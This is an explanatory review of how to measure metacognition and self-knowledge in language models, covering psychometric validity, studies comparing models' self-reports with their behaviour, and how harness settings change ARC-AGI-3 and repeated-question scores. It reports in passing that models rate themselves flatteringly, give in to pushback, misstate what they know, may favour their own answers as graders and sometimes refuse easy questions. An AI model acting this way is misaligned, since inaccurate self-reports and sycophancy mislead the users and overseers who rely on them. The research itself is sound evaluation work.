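# Measuring higher-order reasoning and metacognition in language models

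## What a measure of meta-level ability has to show

Metacognition is noticing how one's own thinking is going and changing course in response. A student uses it when she senses that a proof has gone wrong and starts again. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people for decades, and since about 2023 researchers have also looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A medical chatbot with this ability could tell its sound answers from its guesses and pass the guesses to a clinician.

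Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no consensus on what metacognition means for a language model. Many papers apply the term to any system that rereads and revises its own output. Others reserve it for a model that judges its competence from its internal representations, or for one that changes strategy when the constraints of a task change. "Higher-order" and "meta-level" reasoning are even looser terms, so anyone who wants to measure such an ability has to first specify which one they mean.

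### Three abilities under one name

Higher-order reasoning, in the broad sense, is reasoning about reasoning or beliefs, one's own or someone else's. That covers at least three abilities.

A model may judge its own answers, for example by saying that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that it is 95% sure. It judges well if its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong, which anyone with the answer key can check.

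A model may also know something about its internal states or future behaviour. It might predict which of two gambles it would choose, or report which concept is active in its own computation. Researchers call this introspection, which Liu and colleagues define as gaining knowledge that originates in internal states and that outside observers cannot reach. Such knowledge is usually called privileged access. Privileged access is hard to demonstrate because a model trained on a lot of text about language models can guess its own behaviour much as a well-informed outsider would.

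Theory of mind is the ability to track other people's beliefs. "Anna thinks that Ben believes the keys are in the drawer" is a second-order case because it nests one belief inside another, and each further layer raises the order by one. A model could follow five layers without being able to assess whether its answer was right.

A model that does well on one of the three abilities won't necessarily do well on the others. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), a study of 20 models, uses a battery that separates them at least partly, with 90 questions under metacognition and 116 under social cognition. Researchers who combined these two into a single "meta-reasoning" score would need to justify doing so.

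### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides the mind's work into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising a list of words. The meta level holds a model of the object level and uses it to direct the work. Through monitoring, which Nelson and Narens compared to listening on a telephone handset, the meta level receives information about how the task is going. Through control, which they compared to speaking, it starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. Control by itself returns no information, so a system needs a separate monitoring component to control its work well.

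When a chatbot solves an equation, working through the algebra is object-level work. Estimating a 60% chance that the result is right is monitoring, and redoing the algebra because of that estimate is control. Monitoring can occur without control. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Liu and colleagues describe studies that found something similar in language models, where a model carries information that predicts its success or failure but does not adapt its behaviour accordingly. A test that measures only confidence therefore does not show whether a model has control.

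Monitoring can also be badly wrong, which leads to errors in control. In one experiment by Nelson and a colleague, college students studied each item on a list until they were sure they would recall all of them, but they recalled 49%. Because of results like this, Nelson and Narens refused to take people's reports about their own minds at face value. They proposed to treat introspective reports as behaviour to be explained, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where it distorts. The same approach suits a language model's self-report, meaning any statement it outputs about itself when asked.

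People can predict how hard an item will be to learn, whether they will remember it later, and whether they know an answer they cannot currently recall. Nelson and Narens noted that these judgements about memory do not correlate highly with one another. If human monitoring has several dimensions within memory alone, it is a strong assumption that a single "level" can describe all of a model's self-knowledge.

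### Constructs, reliability and validity

Like anxiety and intelligence, metacognition is not directly observable. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named after. Researchers have to consider it whenever no outside standard is good enough to check the score against. An employer can compare a test meant to predict sales with later sales, but a psychologist has no equivalent standard for a test of anxiety.

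The psychologist can test an interpretation of a score against a set of related predictions. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat at the news of a failed exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) That number shows how well the test predicts sweating, but the test might measure academic ambition rather than anxiety. So they imagined further findings. The test also correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the student's fraternity brothers and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which should be related to ambition. The anxiety interpretation gains support as its predictions hold and those of rival interpretations fail, though no single result proves it.

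A measure of machine metacognition could begin from intuitions as rough as judging temperature by touch, provided that it later improved on them, as thermometers did. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more consistent results, and physicists later explained the readings by the motion of molecules. When touch and a thermometer disagree, people now trust the thermometer.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed it on a continuum with validity, on which agreement between two methods shows reliability if the methods are very similar and validity if they are very different. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Cronbach and Meehl cited a less obvious case, a test of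 reasoning about data whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Such a habit can be as stable as an ability, so scores that reflect it can be just as consistent.

Campbell and Fiske also insisted that a new measure differ from measures of other things. This is called discriminant validity, while convergent validity is agreement with tests of the same construct. Their example of a failure was a test of "social intelligence" from George Washington University. Three of its parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. They correlated at least as well, and often better, with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. On that evidence, the test did not measure a separate ability.

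How far does this apparatus carry over to language models? Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it does carry over, with one large repair. Theories of human testing treat a person's slips as random noise that averages out over many questions. A model's score shifts systematically with things that have little to do with ability. In simplified form, they write the score on a question as

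*score = ability + phrasing + settings + context + noise*

where "settings" covers such things as the randomness of the model's word choice, and "context" covers the surrounding conversation and standing instructions. More questions shrink the noise. They do nothing about a setting that stays the same throughout the test and pushes every score the same way.

### Why a ranking is weaker than a scale

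Even a valid score may carry less information than it appears to. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations used to create them. An ordinal scale records only order. His example is mineral hardness, where the numbers show which mineral is harder but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal units. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the scale, because equal expansions of the thermometer's fluid mark off equal intervals. The zero is still a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

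The difference determines which arithmetic makes sense. Suppose graders place model A at levels 2 and 9 on two tasks, and model B at level 5 on both. A has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the levels record only order, we can relabel level 9 as level 6 without losing information, because it still ranks above 5 and 2. A's average then drops to 4, and B leads. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ranks, which psychologists often used to good effect, but he pointed out that they mislead to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Nobody knows how unequal the steps are on a home-made scale of reasoning levels.

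### Five checks and a chatbot at "level 7"

These ideas yield five checks for any claimed measure of meta-level ability:

1. Does the test define its construct?
2. Does the score repeat?
3. Does it agree with other measures of the same ability?
4. Does it differ from ordinary accuracy?
5. Can one compare the scores of different models?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how well it reasons about its own reasoning, and it replies that it operates at level 7 of 10 on a meta-reasoning scale. The chatbot could produce this reply, which looks like a measurement, without using any actual scale, because the human writing it was trained on contains many ratings out of ten.

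**The construct.** Someone would have to define level 7. Cronbach and Meehl supply a usable form, in which whoever has the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a stated probability. For the chatbot, the definition might be that a level 7 model withdraws at least 80% of its wrong answers when given the chance and keeps at least 90% of its right ones, while a level 6 model falls short of one of those marks. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they make a claim of "level 7 meta-reasoning" possible to disprove. The definition also limits the claim to judging one's own answers, which is a different ability from introspection or reasoning about other people's beliefs.

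A measure should give similar results when it is repeated. To check a chatbot's rating of itself, a user can ask again in a fresh conversation, reword the question, and reverse the scale so that 1 is best. A behavioural test can be run twice, with different questions and on different occasions. Human data suggest that consistent results may be hard to get. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures that score people's confidence against their right and wrong answers. When Rahnev split each person's answers into odd and even trials, the two halves agreed well, with correlations above .8 for every measure given at least 100 trials. Across different days, 12 of the 17 measures stayed below .5 even with 400 trials, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, though this result comes from a single dataset of 70 people. Their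 average confidence was steadier from day to day, at above .86. A chatbot that always rates itself 7 may likewise be showing a stable habit of self-presentation.

There is often less evidence for language models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test in which models choose to keep or withdraw each answer, gave each model every item once and left retesting for later. The paper also lists as a limitation that this choice may reflect response style as much as monitoring.

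**Agreement.** If a self-rating like the 7 is valid, chatbots that rate themselves higher should do better on tests of telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The closest human parallel is discouraging. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, Double (2025) built an eight-item questionnaire with statements such as "I know when I am performing well". It was a good instrument by the usual standards, with an internal consistency of .86 out of 1. Double then compared 179 people's questionnaire scores with how well their confidence tracked their accuracy when judging which box held more dots. For 87 of them, he made the same comparison on abstract reasoning puzzles. Several of the correlations were negative, from about −.15 on the dots to −.28 on the puzzles, so people who rated themselves as better monitors tended to be somewhat worse ones. They also tended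 to be more confident on the dots.

These effects are small, and the more elaborate measures, from signal detection theory, showed no reliable relation in either direction. Double also cites an earlier analysis of 23 studies that found a weak positive correlation of .22. Even the strongest of these relations is too weak for a self-rating to replace a test. These findings also concern people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review of both, stresses that the two can look alike and still differ in many ways. Behavioural probes need to be compared with one another too. For 12 of the 20 models in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, questions asked before the task and questions asked after it gave conflicting results on whether the responses were fit to interpret.

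**Accuracy.** *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can make metacognition look high by accident. If the chatbot gets 98 of 100 questions right and says it is certain every time, its confidence almost matches its success rate, but it has shown no ability to pick out the two errors. Rahnev found that in people, the five simplest measures all rose steeply as the task got easier. Dividing by the score expected from task performance alone removed most of this dependence, though it tended to overcorrect slightly. However, the five simplest measures were also the only ones to reach a retest reliability of .5. They may have been repeatable partly because they also picked up skill at the task, which they were supposed to exclude.

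A language model's score may also reflect its size. Kearns (2025) showed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying "capabilities" from many benchmark scores, the results are often proxies for model size. The chatbot's score of 7 would have to predict something that its accuracy and size do not, such as which of two equally accurate models catches more of its own mistakes. The score could still correlate with accuracy, since knowing a subject plausibly helps one notice errors in it. Campbell and Fiske asked only that a measure agree better with other measures of the same thing than with measures of something else.

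**Comparison.** Suppose a second chatbot rates itself at 6, while the first rated itself at 7. Each used its own scale, so the numbers don't show which model ranks higher. To rank them, a tester would have to give both models the same questions under the same test set-up (instructions, tools, allowance for reasoning and grading method), then check whether the ranking held under reasonable changes to that set-up. A ranking alone would not show that the first model is one level better, or that a new version has gained two levels, because those claims require equal steps between levels. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale, is often used to try to establish equal steps.

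## Asking models to rate and rank themselves

The easiest way to measure a model's ability is to ask the model. Opper's *Among these 8 models, what's your rank of intelligence?*, an online poll, asked eight language models the title question once each. Four ranked themselves fourth, two first, one second and one third, so none placed itself in the bottom half.

Barring ties, the four models that belong in the bottom half all ranked themselves in the top half. At most four of the eight answers are therefore right.

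The models gave little evidence for their rankings. GPT-5.4 called a middle rank "the most defensible choice" without direct comparisons. Kimi K2.5 also chose fourth, reasoning that first would be arrogant and last would be false modesty. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself first, citing its language understanding, reasoning and adaptability, which any of the eight could have cited. Only Sonar Pro quoted published scores for its rivals, and it acknowledged that the same leaderboards listed no models from its own maker, Perplexity.

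### Where a self-rating can come from

A model can produce a plausible rank without knowing anything about its own abilities. Most of its training text predates it and so contains a lot about older models but very little about its current rivals. Grok 4.1 Fast justified ranking itself first partly by comparing itself with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, even though GPT-5.4 was one of the eight models in the poll.

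How modestly or confidently a model rates itself may come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant and teach it how an assistant talks about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' self-ratings tend to be flattering. They asked models to estimate how often they would behave in various harmful ways, then how often "capable AI agents in general" would. The models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower.

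The format of the question matters too. Every model that argued for a middling rank out of eight chose fourth place over fifth, though both are equally close to the middle. Even formatting that users never see can change how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Without the template, the models produced fewer disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and more phrases such as "I feel".

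### Stable answers on a self-efficacy questionnaire

*Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Jackson, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's belief that they can cope with difficulties. Respondents rate ten statements, such as that they "can usually find several solutions" to a problem, from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals range from 10 to 40. Each model took the questionnaire under four conditions: with no task beforehand, after three maths questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts.

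The answers were very stable. When the researchers gave the same prompt three times, 95% of item scores were identical all three times. Shuffling the statements left the total score unchanged in 39 of 40 combinations of model and condition.

Jackson and colleagues also computed Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together:

*α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)*

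Here *k* is the number of items, and variance measures how widely scores spread across the ten models. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If ten items have the same variance and are perfectly correlated, the variance of the total is ten times that sum, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 1/10) = 1. Alpha ranged from 0.785 to 0.915 across the four conditions, which is high and means that a model that rated itself well on one item tended to do so on the others.

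However, a stable habit can produce a high alpha as easily as an ability can, and some of the answers look like habit. The ten models' scores on the statement about getting what one wants when someone stands in the way totaled only 11 or 12, when the lowest possible total is 10. Their scores on the statement about finding several solutions totaled 34 to 37 out of 40. Any assistant trained to be helpful and harmless would be expected to answer this way, however capable it was.

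The totals did not track performance either. All ten models answered every maths question correctly, yet their totals afterwards ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. Because accuracy did not vary, we cannot tell from these results whether self-ratings would follow accuracy on harder questions. The common-sense questions had the same problem. Only the summaries varied in quality. Most of their errors concerned a medical note, but Grok 4, which had the highest self-rating, was one of two models that also missed details in other texts. Three summaries per model are too few to rule out a relation between self-ratings and performance, but they do not support the idea that the questionnaire measures competence.

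The stability also depended on keeping the conversation fixed. Qwen3-30B gave itself the minimum score of 10 with no task and 30 after three maths questions. After the summaries, Gemma 3 27B lowered its total from 21 to 10 when the researchers kept asking whether it was sure. In Jo and Wilson's terms, these are context effects, which repeating the same prompt cannot reveal.

### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

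A defender of self-reports could object that psychologists wrote the self-efficacy scale for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed this objection by writing 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, verbosity and guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests). Alpha was at least .93 for each trait.

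Contreras then tested the models' behavior by having each respond five times to 20 everyday prompts that invited the traits without requiring them, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300. Three language models judged all 2,500, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. Each model thus had three scores on each trait, one from its own answers, one from people and one from the judges.

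Human raters and judges agreed moderately about which models showed more of a trait, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

A correlation near zero can mean that two things are unrelated, or that one of the measurements is too noisy to reveal a relation. If people's ratings of a model were random, no questionnaire could predict them. Contreras therefore split each model's human ratings into random halves many times and checked how well the halves agreed. This gave reliabilities from .31 to .62. Noise limits the correlation that a study can observe, even when the underlying relation is perfect:

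*highest observable correlation = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)*

The questionnaire's reliability was close to 1, so its correlation with the ratings could be at most roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, or .55 to .78 depending on the trait. The average correlation was .09, far below that limit.

Guardedness is the most informative case because people rated it most consistently and agreed most closely with the judges about it. Its ceiling was .78, but the observed correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. With 25 models, the interval runs from −.49 to .16, so any positive relation is probably too weak to be useful.

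The result for verbosity was better, at .40, or 71% of the possible maximum, but the interval still included zero. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote only slightly more words (r = .12).

The models' rankings also depended on the form of the questions. Besides plain statements, Contreras had written short scenarios with four possible responses, meant to measure the same habits. The rankings from the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Despite the high alphas, a ranking from one format would therefore fail the check for repeatability if someone used the other.

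Checking self-reports against a language model's ratings instead of people's saves labour but may mislead. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the ratings of language model judges but only .18 with those of people. A researcher who used only the model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were valid. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive because it comes from a single statistical test with 25 models.

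A model that grades its own work may also rank itself too highly. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, both people and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the models' answers. People scored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview above Sol (64.4% to 59.9%), while Sol scored itself above Gemini (56.0% to 52.9%). Sol may favour its own answers, but people and Sol graded answers from different runs, which could also explain the reversal.

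### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar's experiment helps to explain why self-descriptions predict so little. They used nine evaluations to measure how each model's behaviour varied with the situation. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rates. Across the evaluations, the predictions models made from a description of the situation had a correlation of .04 with their behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject.

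Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24, but two controls predicted a model's behaviour better. Its answers to the same question about AI agents in general correlated with its behaviour at .28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did so at .35. The self-predictions were therefore useful because they reflected general knowledge of how AI assistants tend to behave, which a model can learn from text. The study did not detect that frontier models described themselves any better than small ones.

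These controls are harder to pass for some abilities than for others. In the capability evaluation, the models mostly had difficulty with the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to an individual model. A model can therefore predict its weak subjects well in this evaluation from general information about which subjects are hard for language models.

### Claims to know a fact

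Self-reports about single facts are easier to check than self-reports about character. Analysts test forecasting models on past events. This works only if the model does not already know the outcome, so some analysts ask the model what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the FinDendro benchmark with this practice in mind. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions.

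For each fact, a model was first asked to choose the right value from a short list, usually of four. In a separate prompt it chose again, together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

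| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable, because "correct" covers the 1,340 selected facts and "claimed to know" covers all 2,226. Qian and colleagues' more detailed figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the selected facts. The gap between that and the 76% it got correct is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but still large.

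GPT-5 and GPT-4o were right far more often when they claimed to know a fact than when they denied knowing it. Part of this difference arises because the models both know less and claim to know less about recent periods. Among facts from the same period, the difference fell to 18 percentage points for GPT-5 and was 39 points for GPT-4o.

Ranking the six models by their claimed knowledge would be badly misleading. The two Qwen models, which had the least knowledge, would take the top two places, and GPT-5 would be fourth.

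GPT-5 may sometimes deny knowing an answer because it applies a strict standard to the word "know". It denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct price, $55.51. A person could also recognise the right price in a list without claiming to know it. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. Even if a strict standard makes these denials more reasonable, they would still not be comparable between models.

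An instruction could also make a model claim prior knowledge less often without removing that knowledge. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a prediction and told it to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

Other tasks produce the opposite error. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), every model chose to attempt more of the 490 maths problems than it could solve. The direction of the error depends on both the model and the task, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct self-ratings.

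### Estimates of overall capability

The opening poll asked for more than a claim about one fact. Variengien (2026) put a similar question to current models in a 5 December blog post, *LLMs don't know who they are*. Variengien first asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation). The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. In ordinary chat products, the system prompt supplies those details, so a chatbot that correctly names its version may only be repeating its instructions.

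Variengien also had models estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, even though Haiku is Anthropic's lightweight tier and Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Recent models generally underestimated themselves.

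The models then got access to the web and coding tools, which they could use to test their own abilities. Their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training data ended and inferring that it must be a later release. An outsider could make the same inference, so it is not evidence of privileged access.

Variengien suspects that text about older models shapes these estimates more than the newer models' own record does, even though the newer models solved very hard tasks during training. The post's experiments were quick and did not isolate the cause. If the finding holds up, it is a particular problem for self-ranking, because two models of very different strength would produce about the same estimate.

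### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The best reply to all this is that the questions were too vague. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. They used questionnaires based on psychology's Theory of Planned Behaviour, which are about a particular action in a particular situation. They asked whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in a certain card game, rather than whether it was cautious.

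One study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy (here, giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports on the first three correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, compared with about .47 for people. Answers to standard personality questions correlated with behaviour at no more than .07 on any of the three tasks.

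In a shared conversation, however, the model's stated intention is still part of the text it is responding to, so the model may simply be staying consistent with what it said. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The correlation fell only from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. Across all the tasks combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation.

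The sycophancy result arose because the models had no consistent level of sycophancy for a self-report to describe. They described themselves fairly consistently whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, but their behaviour in one arrangement did not predict their behaviour in the other. On implicit bias, their behaviour was consistent, but when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its responses were more stereotyped.

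So self-reports can predict behaviour if the question is specific and the behaviour is stable. This counts against the view that they are worthless, but does little to support self-ranking. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated their correlations within each model, across about 54 combinations of settings such as instructions and randomness. A positive correlation means that a model's behaviour shifts in the same direction as its stated intentions. This does not put different models on one scale. Similarly, two thermometers can both rise as it gets warmer, but if one reads ten degrees too high, comparing their readings may not show which of two rooms is hotter.

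In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including effort and ability. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted wrong answers at least as well as confidence ratings did. Effort ratings worked best on tasks that required a lot of reasoning. These findings are encouraging, but the same limit applies. The ratings could help a user decide which of a model's answers to check, but not which of two models is better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also leave open whether the ratings reflect any monitoring.

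Models can also rank topics by how well they know them. *Have (A)I Seen this Before?* (Deshpande, Cerezci et al., 2026) compared such rankings of 15 topics with experts' estimates of what language models know. The best method compared each topic with others that the experts had already scored, and its rankings correlated with the experts' at .74 to 1.0. Asking for a ranking worked better than asking for a confidence score. But the experts were estimating what language models in general know, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models mostly share their weak subjects. A good general idea of what language models know could therefore be enough to rank topics accurately, though not to rank one model above another.

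A fairer version of Opper's poll would name all eight models, replace "intelligence" with a defined set of tasks and compare the answers with measured scores. Each model would also rank the other seven from the same information. If GPT-5.4 ranked Kimi K2.5 as accurately as Kimi K2.5 ranked itself, Kimi K2.5's self-ranking would not be evidence of self-knowledge, even if it were correct.

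## ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam: how test conditions change a score

Checking how a model ranks itself against others requires a reliable ranking for comparison, which test scores alone may not provide. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software. Astra therefore leads Fable by 21 points when it uses the adapted software, but trails by about 9 when both use the standard software.

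### The games and their scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark made up of short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two finished.

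The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes,

*level score = (human moves / model's moves)²*

where "human moves" is roughly the median among the people who finished that level, and the ratio cannot exceed 1.15. If people typically need 10 moves and the model takes 20, it earns 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A total of 70% therefore does not mean that a model won 70% of the games. Reasoning between moves is free, however long it goes on.

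### What the adaptation changed

A language model retains nothing from one move to the next except what the surrounding software, or harness, sends back to it. Current models write long hidden reasoning before they reply, so it matters a great deal whether the harness returns that reasoning on the next turn. ARC Prize's standard harness left out the reasoning and carried forward only the model's visible replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

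OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings, which OpenAI uses in its own products, affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without them, Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. The first setting returns earlier reasoning to the model, and the second, called compaction, summarises old conversation instead of cutting it off. With both switched on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

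OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it replies. With the adapted harness, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The model could evidently learn the games, and most of its shortfall in the standard runs came from losing its working notes.

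There are two objections to using adapted harnesses for every score. The first is that people can build their own understanding of a game into a harness, which is why ARC Prize at first barred harnesses from its official scores. Researchers who had seen three of the public games wrote a harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, so this objection hardly applies to them. The second objection is that each company's adaptation is different, so comparing adapted scores means comparing models together with their makers' memory systems. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, with labels.

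The standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it doesn't affect them all equally. A model that habitually writes its plans in its visible replies loses less when its hidden reasoning disappears. This could explain Fable's lead, though the scores alone can't confirm it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features than Claude's.

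| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |

Fable's 97.7% is marked "probably" because ARC Prize's *Results* lists the score without naming the harness. The score is so far above 79% that it likely came from an adapted run. If so, the order of the two models reverses between the columns. The adapted scores also leave little room to tell strong models apart. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, so 2.3 points is worth slightly more than one game.

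### Scoring consistency

Long games give a harness many chances to affect the score. Single questions avoid that problem, but a model may still answer the same question differently on another try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt, and another language model graded the answers.

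If *c* of a model's six answers to a question are right, its single-try score is *c*/6. The stricter score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right:

*chance that all four are right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)*

Here *C*(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. Six right answers give 15/15, or 1, five give 5/15, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. Kelly and colleagues multiplied the results for the four questions in a family to get the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 in a family thus scores 96% on a single try and 33% on the strict measure.

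The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Much of that drop follows from requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 in each family. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered across families, it would pass about 0.97⁴, or 89%. The top models are much closer to the second case. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of questions right four times out of four and 97.9% right at least once in four, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it missed every time.

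The strict score therefore mixes questions a model cannot answer correctly with questions it answers correctly only sometimes. Across all 18 models, each kind accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. Kelly and colleagues call the measure reliability, but psychologists use that word to mean consistency, so in their sense a model that gives the same wrong answer six times is perfectly reliable.

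Reasoning effort changed the order of the models here too:

| Model | Single try, highest effort | All 16 right, highest effort | All 16 right, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

Astra leads Neon by almost 7 points at the highest effort and trails it by more than 12 at low effort. Scoring rules also affect the results. Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time. Without the refusals, its strict score would have been 67.4%.

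These percentages are not estimates of how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, and they did not repeat the exercise 16 times.

### How big a gap has to be

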